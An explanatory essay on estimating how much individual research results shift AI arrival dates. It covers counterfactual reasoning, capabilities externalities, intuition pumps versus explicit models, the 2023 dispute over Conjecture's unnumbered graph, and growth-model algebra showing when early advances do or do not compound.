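# Quantitative models and intuition pumps in estimating how research shifts AI timelines

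## What does it mean for a piece of research to shift AI timelines?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability, usually given as a probability distribution over dates. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, an older interview with an AI alignment researcher, the forecast is 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The level of capability matters as much as the dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) found that most earlier forecasts were about a general notion such as "high-level machine intelligence", and that nobody had a metric for progress towards it.

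Researchers also argue about how much a particular paper, tool or product brings the arrival of AI forward. This amount is the timeline shift. If AI arrives at date T with the research and would arrive at date T₀ without it, the shift is T₀ − T, which is positive when the research makes AI come sooner.

The comparison is between the actual world and a counterfactual one, which never happened. Suppose a lab publishes a cheaper way to train language models, and a second lab would otherwise have found the same method six months later. The right comparison is with a world that gets the method six months later, and using a world that never gets it would inflate the shift. Nobody will ever observe T₀, so every estimate of a shift depends on a model of how AI progress works, even if that model exists only in someone's head.

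A person can be unsure by decades about when advanced AI will arrive and still have good grounds for thinking that one minor paper moved the date by less than a week. A recession or a chip shortage would move T and T₀ by similar amounts, so most of the uncertainty from such events cancels out in the difference between the two dates.

A forecast can also get a date right without showing how much any one piece of research changed it. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and extended the line. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out, the extrapolation correctly gave 1997 as the year a program would surpass Garry Kasparov. But nobody could tell from the line how much later that would have happened without a particular search algorithm, because the plot contained only ratings and dates.

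### Moving a date and moving a belief

People say "this shortened timelines" to mean either that AI will now arrive earlier or that they have changed their minds about when it will arrive.

Here, shifting AI timelines means changing the actual arrival date of AI, rather than forecasts of that date. The two can change separately. Suppose a testing group gives an existing language model a new set of exam problems, and the model does far better than anyone expected. A forecaster moves her median date from 2045 to 2040, but the actual date hasn't changed, because the model could already solve those problems before the test and nobody has built anything new. Conversely, if a company finds a large saving in training cost and keeps it secret, the actual date moves while outside forecasts stay the same.

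A change in beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive is harder to separate from a change in the date itself once people act on those beliefs. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is the standard example. In 2023, commenters on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, argued about how much the release had done. One held that it mostly brought people's beliefs about language models closer to what the models could already do, and that this would have happened by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. Another replied that the release had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and attracted about $10 billion of investment. Both thought that the release had changed beliefs and then behaviour, but they disagreed about how much this had moved the date. One guess was one to four weeks, and the other was eight to sixteen. The guesses are rough, but they estimate the right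 quantity, which is the difference in the date between the actual world and one where OpenAI did not release ChatGPT.

A similar case involves an overhang, which is capability that existing systems and hardware could already support but that nobody has yet drawn out. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its intermediate steps before it answers. According to the essay, a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the trick for a few years before it spread, and labs began to train models to reason in that way once it became public. If this account is right, wider knowledge of an old finding shifted timelines. The essay does not estimate by how much, and the history alone is not enough to produce an estimate.

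### Level gains and rate gains

A piece of research can speed up progress in two ways, and they need different information to estimate.

A level gain is a one-time increase in capability or efficiency. For example, a new training method might cut the computation that every later model needs by 10% and change nothing else. A rate gain is a lasting increase in the speed of progress. For example, a software tool could let every AI researcher work 1% faster from then on.

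If progress otherwise runs at a steady pace, a level gain worth one month of progress brings AI forward by one month, whether it was due in 2030 or 2060, so the shift can be estimated without forecasting the date. The effect of a rate gain accumulates for as long as there is work left to do, so estimating the shift requires at least a rough timeline. Research that is 1% faster saves about five weeks if ten years of work remain and about fifteen weeks if thirty years remain. Much of the disagreement about small advances is over whether they are level gains or rate gains, since a step up in capability might itself make later research faster.

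### Capabilities externalities

Most of the argument about timeline shifts is about research that was not meant to speed up AI. A capabilities externality is progress in AI capabilities that occurs as a side effect of such research. For example, a team trying to make a model more truthful may also make it more accurate in general.

The term "externality" comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), which describes a chart with general capabilities on one axis and a measure of safety on the other. A researcher trying to improve an existing model's safety score may raise that score and leave general capabilities unchanged, or she may raise both. The increase in general capabilities is the externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that a better safety score achieved this way does not show that anyone is safer, though they do not treat the externality as bad in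 itself, since a more capable system can avoid some failures and commit others.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict those judgements. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. This can make a model more honest or less abusive, which is why safety researchers worked on it. It can also make a model better at summarising documents and writing code because, they write, "users prefer smarter models".

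They ask researchers to measure both effects. Someone working on anomaly detection, the task of noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data, should report how much the method improves both detection and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Their own plot of such results shows ordinary models getting better at both together, while some methods improve detection alone. Few claims in this area are backed by a real measurement like this. But to convert a two-point gain on ImageNet into a shift in weeks, someone still has to work out whether leading developers would adopt the method, how much progress the two points represent, and how soon another group would have developed it.

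Hendrycks and Mazeika also drew up a questionnaire for researchers to attach to their safety papers, including a question about how the work might hasten general capabilities. The answers vary a good deal in how much they concede. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from human feedback, says that better reward modelling may bring further capability gains in state-of-the-art systems and so hasten existential risk. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) says that it hastens AI only in the way that any comprehensive model of society might help people think about technology. Both answers describe how the work could speed up AI but not by how much, so a reader cannot tell whether the effect admitted in *The Expertise Problem* is an hour or a month.

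### Explicit models, intuition pumps and mechanistic accounts

An explicit model is a set of stated equations or arithmetic steps with numbers that others can check and change. Hobbhahn and Räuker use a very small one in an Effective Altruism Forum post to estimate how much AI research concerns safety. They searched a preprint archive for 2021 and found 533 papers with safety keywords and about 35,000 on machine learning and artificial intelligence in general, a share of roughly 1.5%. With more keywords, the general count rises to 47,000 and the share falls to about 1.1%. They say funding or headcount might be a better measure, and anyone who agrees can use those numbers instead.

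An intuition pump is a thought experiment or illustration designed to draw out an intuitive judgement. *The milk of human intentionality* (Dennett, 1980) introduced the term in a reply to the philosopher John Searle. Searle had imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, the man produces written replies that a Chinese speaker outside believes come from another Chinese speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes Searle's conclusion that if the man does not understand Chinese by running the program, no digital computer understands it on that basis alone.

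Dennett thought the story was convincing because of what it left out. Readers picture a man shuffling slips of paper, but not the memory, knowledge of the world and reasoning that any program capable of such a conversation would need. He argued that the conclusion stops looking obvious once readers picture these too. Dennett (1996), in *Chapter 10 "Intuition Pumps"*, recalls that he first used "intuition pump" as a term of abuse for something that was not a proper argument.

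He later used the term much more widely, and often as praise. His examples include Plato's cave, Descartes's evil demon and Hobbes's state of nature. He knew of no philosopher who regarded any of these as a logically sound argument, yet they still shape how people approach a problem. In an interview with Big Think he compared them to Aesop's fables and called them "persuasion machines", most useful when people are confused about what the right questions are. To identify a bad one, he varied the details of the story and checked whether the intuition survived. The debate over AI timelines has intuition pumps too. One is a hypothetical graph in Conjecture's 2023 essay, which has no numbers and shows a small early advance pushing a rising curve upwards.

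A mechanistic account describes the causes of AI progress and how a change in one affects the others. Writers on internet forums often call this a gears-level model. It would cover, for example, how many experiments a lab gives up when chips become scarce, how much of the loss extra researchers can make up, and how much more slowly the lab's algorithms then improve. Nobody yet has a tested account like this for AI progress as a whole.

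These labels describe different properties, and one piece of reasoning can have several. The chess extrapolation was explicit but had no mechanism. Someone could describe a mechanism in words, without numbers. A toy model with invented numbers can be an intuition pump.

For example, we can add two premises to the paper count above, purely for illustration: every paper contributes equally to AI capability, and ten years of work remain at the present pace. If the safety papers vanished and nobody replaced them, progress would run about 1.5% slower and AI would arrive about eight weeks later. That estimate isn't credible, because real papers differ enormously in what they contribute and the ten-year figure is arbitrary. But the calculation makes it feel natural that a small field has a small effect. Hobbhahn and Räuker suggest that safety researchers may be unusually prone to accelerate AI,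 because so many of them focus on its most advanced forms. If each safety paper counts for five ordinary ones, the delay becomes about forty weeks, and it feels less natural to assume the effect is small. The toy model can prompt either intuition, but a critic can identify the exact premise that separates them, which is harder to do with a drawing of a curve.

Philosophers of science also use models that are not calibrated to data from any actual science. Pesonen (2024), in *Highly idealized models of scientific inquiry as conceptual systems*, discusses a simulation by Kevin Zollman in which imaginary scientists choose repeatedly between two theories. Each experiment succeeds or fails at random, with odds that the scientists do not know. When everyone sees every result, a run of misleading early results can lead the whole community to settle on the worse theory. When each scientist sees the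 results of only a few colleagues, some hold out and may eventually persuade the rest. Pesonen argues that such models are still useful as tools that "engender rather than replace intuitions". Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021), in *The computational philosophy*, go further and argue that simulations serve some philosophical goals better than thought experiments do, partly because a computer works through consequences that a person imagining the same scene would miss. Both positions leave open whether a model resembles the world. That is the hard part of estimating a timeline shift, because people want to know how much time the research adds or removes in the actual world.

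### Why researchers want an estimate

Timelines help safety researchers decide which problems are urgent. Estimates of how much research shifts timelines help them decide whether a project that looks useful does more harm than good by leaving less time for everything else. How much the lost time matters depends on views about AI that these estimates can't settle. Hobbhahn and Räuker describe a range of such views. Some people think anything that makes advanced AI come earlier is bad, some tolerate it as a side effect, and some think careful developers should stay at the frontier to control who gets access.

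The size of the shift still matters to most of these people. Some researchers say they need to advance capabilities in order to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of safety problems need no such advance, and that safety researchers can let the rest of the field produce new capabilities and study them afterwards. But if the rest of the field would produce the same advance almost immediately, the safety researcher loses little by waiting and does little harm by going ahead. The choice matters much only when the others would take longer, and a shift estimate has to include how much longer.

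Publishing research may shift timelines beyond the effect of doing it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, decided to keep its results private by default because they might speed up other people's research. Even announcing a result without details can do that, because competitors learn that it is feasible. EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, used this point to defend releasing a model similar to OpenAI's GPT-3. It wanted more people to be able to do safety research on such a model, and it claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came the moment OpenAI published the paper. If that figure is right, an open copy adds almost nothing to the shift, but the case for releasing one is much weaker if the paper did only half the damage.

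## What was the 2023 dispute over a graph without equations?

Conjecture's essay with the unnumbered graph, published on 15 February 2023, argued against trying to improve safety by speeding up AI research. It started from the premise that faster public progress is obviously bad for anyone who thinks unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) has more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe. In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked for equations, and the graph's author declined to write any. Their exchange was short, but both explained fairly plainly what they thought a model was for.

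### The argument behind the graph

Conjecture was answering two views that alignment researchers had defended in public, and it named Shah and Paul Christiano among those researchers. One view, based on replaceability, is that doing work now causes little harm if someone else would do similar work shortly afterwards. The other is that researchers should draw out overhangs early to avoid a sudden jump later.

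Conjecture disputed the argument from replaceability on the grounds that markets become efficient only when well-informed people compete hard. It argued that before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the frontier of machine learning, and they faced little commercial pressure. So a method that seems obvious to one researcher may not be obvious to anyone else, and it could take a long time for a second person to discover it.

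Its other premise was that a line of research often follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and flattens once people have exhausted the idea. The early part looks exponential. In the graph, one curve follows the default path, and another starts a little higher after an early gain. A red line marks the first "lethal" AGI, which is also the deadline for solving alignment. The raised curve reaches that line much sooner than the default one.

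Market inefficiency affects how much sooner a researcher makes a discovery than anyone else would have, and the curve is supposed to magnify that lead. If nobody else would have found a method for three years, the shift in timelines could be large even without magnification. Conjecture could therefore be wrong about the curve and still be right that researchers overestimate how replaceable they are.

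Conjecture also warned that if every alignment researcher dismissed her own contribution as negligible, the accelerations would add up. This argument doesn't depend on a curve either. Suppose two safety researchers would find the same method a month apart, and nobody else would find it for two years. The first to find it can truthfully say she sped it up by only a month. But if both hold back, the method arrives about two years later.

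### Shah's objection and the author's reply

In a comment under Conjecture's essay, Shah objected that the "small" step in the graph was not small. It put the raised curve ahead by a third to a half of the time left until catastrophe. At the lower end, that is as much progress as everyone else combined would make in a third of the remaining time. He suggested that a step of that size would require something like a training method that reached GPT-3's performance with GPT-2's computation.

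Another commenter reached a similar conclusion by comparing the heights of the curves. When the raised curve reaches AGI, it is about twice as high as the default one. If both double at the same rate, the early step must have doubled capability. A step that brings AGI in ten years instead of fifteen is worth five years of progress, because the default curve takes five years to catch up. On those figures, capability doubles every five years, and AGI is only three doublings away. A doubling looks small at the left of the graph because both curves are low there. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios take up equal heights, the gap between them is constant.

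This commenter thought it more realistic to shift the curve sideways, which treats a research result as a one-time gain, so a lead that is small now is still small at the deadline. The commenter acknowledged that overhangs and effects on the research community complicate this approach, but considered it a better starting point.

Shah wanted Conjecture to "write down equations for your model and plug in actual numbers". He expected this to make it much more obvious that the picture was not a reasonable model of AI progress.

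The graph's author replied that it was a quick digital version of a whiteboard drawing, meant as an intuition pump, with no mathematical insight beyond "remember that compounding effects exist". The author argued that people at the bottom of the curve lack the information to see how much their work will matter, so an action that seems small to them may have a big effect later, and gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of investment. The author said that more graphs and equations "wouldn't be a great marginal use of our time". Shah was welcome to try, but the author warned that it was hard because "no one has a sufficiently gears-level model of progress".

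Shah answered with the standard equation for exponential growth and argued that, if capabilities follow it, compounding adds nothing to the timeline shift.

### Does the graph represent the claim?

The caption under the graph in Conjecture's essay attributes the large later effects of a small early increase to exponential growth, which is a claim about how AI progress works. In the reply to Shah, the author mostly defended a claim about what people notice, namely that researchers underestimate the effect of their own advances. The step in the graph was actually large, but that doesn't undermine this second claim, which is that such a step looks small to the person taking it.

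But then the argument barely depends on exponential growth. Evidence about researchers' judgement would support it better. For example, one could compare what teams expected from their results with what other labs later achieved with them. The author's reply to Shah included no such evidence.

A commenter who broadly shared Conjecture's caution tried to work out what the graph could support. The commenter thought it obvious that an early improvement can leave capability much higher at later dates, but not that it also brings a fixed threshold disproportionately closer. The commenter thought the second claim was false for an exponential curve shifted upwards, but possibly true for a curve that grows faster than an exponential, and wanted to see a quantitative model.

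One person objected to treating the claim that early advances bring AGI disproportionately closer as worth considering when the argument for it was clearly wrong, and replied that the commenter should have made clear that the post was "zero evidence" for it. The commenter agreed that this was roughly their view of the model and added a note to the original comment. But the commenter did not speak for Conjecture and still thought the claim might be true on other grounds. The graph gives readers who already believed the claim no further reason to believe it, but they need not abandon it either.

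Conjecture gave a seemingly better reason elsewhere in the comments. It argued that the field did not have to settle on large, general-purpose language models, and that GPT-2 and GPT-3 set its direction by drawing attention to scale. Researchers might otherwise have worked on symbolic systems, or on dividing problems among smaller networks. If this is right, an early result can matter much more than the months of progress it contains, because it changes what other researchers work on next.

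A single curve with a fixed growth rate can't represent that. A model would need a separate curve for each direction the field might take, and an estimate of how much the result changed the odds of each. As an invented example, suppose the slower direction reaches AGI ten years after the faster one, and a paper raises the chance of the faster one by one percentage point. The expected shift is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. Someone who thinks the paper raised the chance by twenty points would calculate a shift of two years.

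### Who has to prove what?

Conjecture also argued that advancing AI capabilities requires an "overwhelming" case, not just a plausible one. Most people accept that stealing or killing is sometimes necessary, but they want strong evidence that it was necessary in a particular case. Conjecture wanted acceleration to be treated the same way. Money, prestige and attention reward work on capabilities far more than work on alignment, so people will find arguments for capabilities work faster, whether or not those arguments are good. Any group can also go ahead without asking the others.

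The worry about groups acting alone is reasonable. Suppose ten groups each have the same result, which should stay private, and each group has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. A stricter standard for everyone is a sensible way to lower that chance.

Shah rejected Conjecture's claim that people had put much more effort into arguing for advancing capabilities than into arguing for caution. He agreed that this was true of the wider world, but did not think it should affect what alignment researchers believe. Among alignment researchers, the only arguments he could find for advancing capabilities were a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment of his own and one short post by someone else. The case for slowing AI down had at least one full-length essay and its own category of posts on the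 forum. He later remembered two more arguments for going faster, that geopolitics might get worse and that AGI might help with the world's other problems, but did not change his mind.

Conjecture answered that alignment researchers are part of the wider world, since they care about status like everyone else and many of them work at companies that build advanced AI. Shah said he would not have objected to a warning that such surroundings might bias people towards capabilities work. But he thought arguments from their own community influenced alignment researchers far more, because they put the chance of catastrophe above 10% while most of the world thinks the idea is silly.

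The evidence on incentives was all personal. Conjecture described pressures that Shah had not felt at either place he had worked, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and DeepMind's alignment team. The commenter who had made the concession about the graph did feel them, and found capabilities work easier to fund and more prestigious. A reply listed pressures in the other direction, including discomfort at contributing to a problem that could end humanity and a preference for mathematical puzzles over engineering. Nobody cited a survey, so the exchange doesn't show which experience is more common.

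Shah also thought that Conjecture had miscategorized replaceability, which is a reason to think a piece of work does little harm and could not be used to justify pure capabilities research. This seems right, and it limits where the demand for an overwhelming case applies. A researcher who proposes to speed up AI on purpose may be obliged to give unusually strong evidence of the benefits. But whether a safety paper moves the date by a day or a year is a factual question, and assuming it is a year until someone proves otherwise will often give the wrong answer.

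Applying extra scrutiny still requires some estimate of how much the research accelerates capabilities. Much useful safety research has some effect on capabilities, so anyone who applies the stricter standard has to decide how much acceleration triggers it. The same cautious commenter ran into this problem after suggesting that it is prudent to leave an overhang alone unless one is nearly certain of the consequences. A reply compared this to refusing any action with a negative effect, however large its benefits. The commenter withdrew the strong version and claimed instead that the benefit of closing an overhang is usually much smaller than the harm from shorter timelines. That claim requires at least a rough guess at both the benefit and the harm.

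Others doubted that holding back was the safe default. *In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve*, a reply posted in April 2023, gives examples of caution that backfired. Prohibition strengthened organised crime in the United States, and fighting forest fires too aggressively raises the risk of enormous ones. The reply also has its own intuition pump, in which a player has ten minutes to make a pendulum hit a blue button on one wall, and gets nothing if it hits a red button on the opposite wall. The pendulum is too heavy to lift straight to the blue button, so the player has to swing it back and forth, which also sends it towards the red button.

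The pendulum story has no more numbers for AI than Conjecture's graph, and it supports the opposite conclusion. A commenter pointed out that the strategy depends on knowing where the red button is, but nobody knows at what level AI would escape human control.

### Do missing mechanisms excuse missing numbers?

The graph's author was right that nobody has a tested account of what drives AI progress, which is a serious obstacle to working out how many weeks a particular paper takes off the timeline. But equations can also show what a set of assumptions implies, and this doesn't require knowing how AI progress works. The commenter who compared the heights of the curves needed only the drawing and an assumption about doubling times. The author would have seen the same problem before publication by writing down a starting level, a growth rate and the size of the step, which takes minutes. The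 remark about poor use of time is much more persuasive when applied to building a good causal model of AI progress, which might take years.

The lack of a mechanism is also a problem for the drawing, because somebody still had to choose the curve's shape and the size of its step. If nobody understands progress well enough to justify an equation, nobody can justify that particular curve either. Shah's equation was open to the same doubt, but he claimed only that compounding changes nothing if capabilities grow exponentially. Anyone who thinks they grow differently can reject that assumption and propose another equation.

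Insisting on numbers takes time, but a stronger objection is that it can leave out whatever is hard to measure. Ngo's *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) argues that economic reasoning works well for short-term benefits because people can measure them, but works poorly for longer-term ones, such as a group's ability to survive when others turn against it. According to a comment below it, economic concepts get more deference because they have formalisms, even when these are incomplete or misleading. An equation for timeline shifts could mislead in the same way if it counted savings in training cost but left out a race between companies because nobody knew how to model it. Ngo concedes that people who reason in economic terms did well at predicting the spread of AI and the scale of investment in it.

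Ngo's essay also led to a small repeat of the 2023 dispute. It listed the idea that preventing overhangs can make up for the harm of speeding up AI as an example of excessively economic thinking. A commenter called this a misleading summary of Christiano's position, since Christiano thinks accelerating AI is generally bad. Ngo changed the wording to say that the benefits "largely offset" the harms, but the commenter still preferred to say that the side effects are less bad than they might seem. Neither Ngo nor the commenter gave a figure for how much of the harm is offset. Someone who thinks preventing overhangs cancels 30% of the harm would accept only the commenter's wording, while someone who thinks it cancels 80% could accept both.

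## Does an early advance compound into a larger shift?

In the comments under Conjecture's essay, Shah claimed that compounding adds nothing to a timeline shift. He based this on one equation, dC/dt = kC, where C is capability, dC/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a fixed growth rate, so capability grows by the same percentage every year. His rule was to estimate the shift as the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress now.

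He was right about exponential growth, and his rule also holds for many other curves. It fails when research money and staff grow at a rate that doesn't depend on the advance, or when the advance makes all later research faster. Neither Shah nor Conjecture worked through those two cases, though the algebra for them is short.

### Exponential growth

Suppose a research result multiplies capability by 1 + x, so that x = 0.1 is a 10% gain. Without the result, ordinary exponential growth at a rate of k per year would have taken ln(1 + x)/k years to reach the same level. Above that level, capability follows the same curve but that much later without the result, so the timeline shift stays at ln(1 + x)/k years.

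The formula doesn't include the date of the gain, so a 10% gain in 2020 and a 10% gain in 2030 bring AI forward by the same amount.

Suppose capability depends only on how efficiently algorithms use computation, and this efficiency triples every year, to use a round number. Then k is ln 3, or about 1.1, and a 10% gain saves about 32 days. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training needed to match GPT-2's prediction error, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the saving would be 37 days.

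Developers also buy more chips, so effective compute (training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows faster than efficiency alone. If capability follows effective compute and effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the same 10% gain saves only about 13 days, because the field can make up the difference with hardware as well as ideas. In that case, applying Shah's rule to algorithmic progress alone would overstate the shift by a factor of about two and a half.

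Compounding adds nothing to the 32-day shift. After a 10% gain in capability, dC/dt is 10% higher at every later moment than it would have been, so progress is faster. But the default world reaches the same speed 32 days later, when it reaches the same capability. Adding the faster growth to the 32 days would therefore count the same head start twice.

A commenter showed this by redrawing Conjecture's graph on a logarithmic scale. Taking logarithms turns C = C₀exp(kt) into ln C = ln C₀ + kt, a straight line with slope k. A gain of x raises the line by ln(1 + x) without changing its slope, so the new line is parallel to the old one. The horizontal distance between them is the vertical distance divided by the slope, or ln(1 + x)/k, which is the formula above.

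On an ordinary scale, the lines become curves, and the vertical gap between them grows. Suppose capability starts at 100 units and triples every year. A 10% gain puts one world 10 units ahead at the start and about 590,000 units ahead after ten years, but its lead in time is 32 days throughout.

### Growth that depends only on the level reached

The same reasoning applies to any model in which the speed of progress depends only on current capability, or dC/dt = f(C). The time needed to get from C₁ to C₂ is the integral of dC/f(C) from C₁ to C₂. If a research result raises capability from C₁ to C₂ immediately, later progress follows the same path as before, but earlier by that amount of time. Shah's rule therefore still holds.

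The cautious commenter under the essay suggested that early gains might bring AI disproportionately closer under hyperbolic growth, where the percentage growth rate rises with capability and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one way AI research could grow hyperbolically. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research input rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Progress then becomes hyperbolic if the extra input speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

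The simplest hyperbolic model is dC/dt = aC². If R years remain until C reaches infinity, raising C by a fraction x brings that date forward by R × x/(1 + x) years. A 10% increase brings it forward by about 332 days if ten years remain, and by about 33 days if one year remains.

The early gain is worth ten times as much as the late one, which seems to support Conjecture, but the lead it creates does not grow over time. With ten years left, the field is growing at only about 10% a year, so a 10% gain is nearly a year of progress when someone makes it. That lead stays at 332 days throughout, while the gap in capability widens. The world with the early gain starts 10% ahead, and nine years later it is eleven times as capable as the other one. A graph of capability could therefore give the false impression that the lead in time had grown enormously.

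On a standard logistic S-curve, by contrast, a 10% gain made halfway up saves about twice as much time as one made near the bottom, because by then the field takes longer to add 10%. Conjecture's essay starts from the premise that progress often follows an S-curve, which implies that the later advance matters more, at least if AI arrives before the curve flattens out.

In all of these cases, the time saved by a small gain is the percentage gain divided by the field's current percentage growth rate. A 1% gain in a field growing 50% a year saves about a week, whether growth is about to speed up or slow down. For the arithmetic to be exact, the growth rate has to be continuously compounded.

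This also means that the shift doesn't depend on how strongly AI speeds up its own development, which is much harder to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues judge that this feedback is currently probably too weak to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds such an acceleration in 49% of his simulations. He holds people and chips fixed, so the speed of progress in his model depends only on the technology level. He doesn't calculate timeline shifts, but his equations imply that a one-month lead would still be one month in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

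The choice of scale doesn't matter either. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) measures AI by its time horizon, which is how long a task, in human working time, a system can complete at a given success rate. The paper points out that an AI able to do everything human experts can do would have an infinite horizon, so this measure must eventually rise faster than exponentially if such systems are ever built. Another measure of the same systems might rise exponentially throughout. Changing the measure rescales the vertical axis both with and without the early advance, but doesn't change the dates.

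### What remains if somebody else finds it

All these figures assume that nobody else would have found the same result before AI arrived. If another lab would have found it six months later, the type of growth does make a difference.

Under exponential growth, the other lab's discovery would have multiplied capability by the same 1.1, so capability in the two worlds would have been equal from then on. If AI arrives after that, the six months of faster progress don't change the arrival date, except through whatever the other lab achieves with the effort it no longer has to spend on the method.

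Under the simple hyperbolic model, a world that gets the method six months early stays about 17 days ahead after the other world gets it too, because its higher level of capability raises its percentage growth rate during those six months. The lead is the same whether capability in the model reaches infinity in ten years or thirty.

Hyperbolic growth supports one version of Conjecture's claim, that getting a step early can permanently move the date even if the step was coming anyway. But the lasting effect is about a tenth of the six-month head start, and Conjecture's graph requires an effect larger than the head start.

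### Research input that grows on its own schedule

The models so far make the speed of progress depend on capability alone. In practice, universities train more researchers and chip factories expand for many reasons, and most of that growth would happen with or without a particular paper. A common equation from growth economics includes this:

dA/dt = cLᵖA^q

A is the level of technology, L is research input, and c is a constant. The exponent p measures how much extra input helps and is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent q measures how the existing level of technology affects further progress. When q is below 1, each percentage gain takes more research than the last. Tadepalli uses the same equation with different letters.

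He also integrates it, which shows that the level of technology depends on the total research done so far, adjusted for duplication. A result that saves the field some work therefore saves a fixed quantity of research. The number of days saved depends on how large the field is when it would otherwise have done that work.

Tadepalli's paper doesn't include the rest of the derivation, which takes one more step. Suppose L grows at rate n, so the field's research output grows at rate pn. The worlds with and without the result do research on the same schedule. When AI arrives in the world with the result, the other world still has to do the research that the result saved, but its field is larger by then. If that research would have taken the field 30 days when the result appeared, and AI arrives T years later, the shift is 30 × exp(−pnT) days.

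With pn = 0.2 and T = 5, the 30-day advance shrinks to 11 days. If p is 1, the advance is like saving 1,000 researchers 30 days of work each, or 30,000 researcher-days. Five years later, the field has about 2,700 researchers, who would do that much work in 11 days.

If research input is falling, the lead grows. With pn = −0.1, perhaps because investors have lost interest, a 30-day lead grows to 49 days after five years, because the saved work would take longer with fewer people left to do it. A small shift does become a larger one in this case, but not through compounding.

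The exponent q does not affect how quickly a lead of a given number of days fades, though it does affect how many days a 10% gain is worth when it happens and how long the field takes to reach AI.

In this model, if L grows steadily and q is below 1, technology also settles into exponential growth, so a chart of past progress would look the same as it would under Shah's equation, dC/dt = kC. But a month's lead lasts indefinitely under Shah's equation, while in this model two-thirds of it is gone after five years. An exponential trend therefore isn't enough to show that capabilities obey Shah's equation, and his conclusion also depends on why the trend is exponential.

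Davidson (2022), in *Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, finds the same fading when he estimates how much good a philanthropist does by funding research and development. In his simplified example, a 1% increase in global research spending for one year leaves everyone's income 0.01% higher in every later year. He then allows for ideas getting harder to find, so that the two-hundredth researcher-year yields roughly half as much as the hundredth. The percentage benefit now shrinks towards zero over time, because the extra research uses up easy ideas that people would otherwise have found later, which makes later research less productive.

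The percentage lead can shrink while the lead in days stays the same. If the field stays the same size while ideas get harder to find, growth slows, and a constant lead of 30 days corresponds to a smaller and smaller percentage. The lead in days shrinks only if research input grows.

The fading formula still holds when AI systems do research, if we model research input as the product of two parts, one that grows on its own schedule and one that depends on how good AI already is. In that case, n is the growth rate of the first part only. Strong feedback from AI also makes T shorter, so the lead has less time to fade. If AI systems replaced all outside growth in research input, n would be zero and Shah's rule would apply again.

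### Making research itself faster

If an early advance speeds up the research that follows, the lead keeps growing as long as work remains. Research that is 1% faster saves about 36 days over ten years of steady work.

That figure also depends on how the field grows. If research input grows as in the example above, with pn = 0.2, the saving falls to about 16 days. The tool still saves 1% of the total research, but the field does most of its research in the later years, when it is large and can do that 1% quickly.

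The philosopher Toby Ord draws the same distinction for humanity's whole future in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. In his terms, an advancement makes everything happen a fixed amount of time earlier, and a speed-up compresses the whole future by some percentage. He expects even one year's advancement to be very hard to achieve because, as in Shah's rule, it might take something comparable to a year's work by everyone alive.

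Ord also thinks that many apparent speed-ups are only advancements. If a speed-up is possible, somebody will probably cause it eventually, and whoever does so first only makes it happen earlier. Agriculture, for instance, arose independently in at least five parts of the world.

The same goes for a research tool. If a team releases one that makes all AI research 1% faster, and another team would have released an equivalent two years later, the first team has sped up two years of research by 1%. That saves about seven days, whether AI is ten years away or thirty. So if others would soon have produced the same speedup, estimating the time saved requires an estimate of how soon they would have done so, but not even a rough AI timeline.

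It can be hard to tell from data whether a given advance was a level gain or a rate gain. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* discusses the training of models to act as agents in 2024 and 2025, which may have caused time horizons to rise faster. The paper says a lasting increase in the growth rate is more likely, but that developers may have made the easiest improvements first, in which case growth will slow again.

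Over long periods, a shorter doubling time saves much more time than a one-time doubling of horizons. According to Tadepalli, horizons have doubled every four to seven months. Suppose they double every seven months, and a system has to go from 16-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, which take a human about a month of work. A one-time doubling saves seven months, while cutting the doubling time to four months saves ten. If the target is 1,600 hours, the one-time doubling still saves seven months, but the shorter doubling time saves twenty.

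### The $2 billion discovery

The graph's author gave Shah one numerical example. Suppose a discovery brings an extra $2 billion of investment into AI capabilities, and the money compounds at 20% a year. After ten years, the extra investment has grown to far more than $2 billion. If the same discovery comes at the end of those ten years instead, the money has had no time to compound, and total investment is lower.

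$2 billion does become about $12.4 billion, but the example leaves out all other investment. Suppose total investment is $200 billion a year and also grows by 20% a year. The discovery raises it by 1%, to $202 billion. After ten years, the totals are about $1,238 billion without the discovery and $1,251 billion with it, still 1% apart. At 20% a year, investment grows by 1% in about 20 days, so the discovery puts investment about 20 days ahead, both after one year and after ten.

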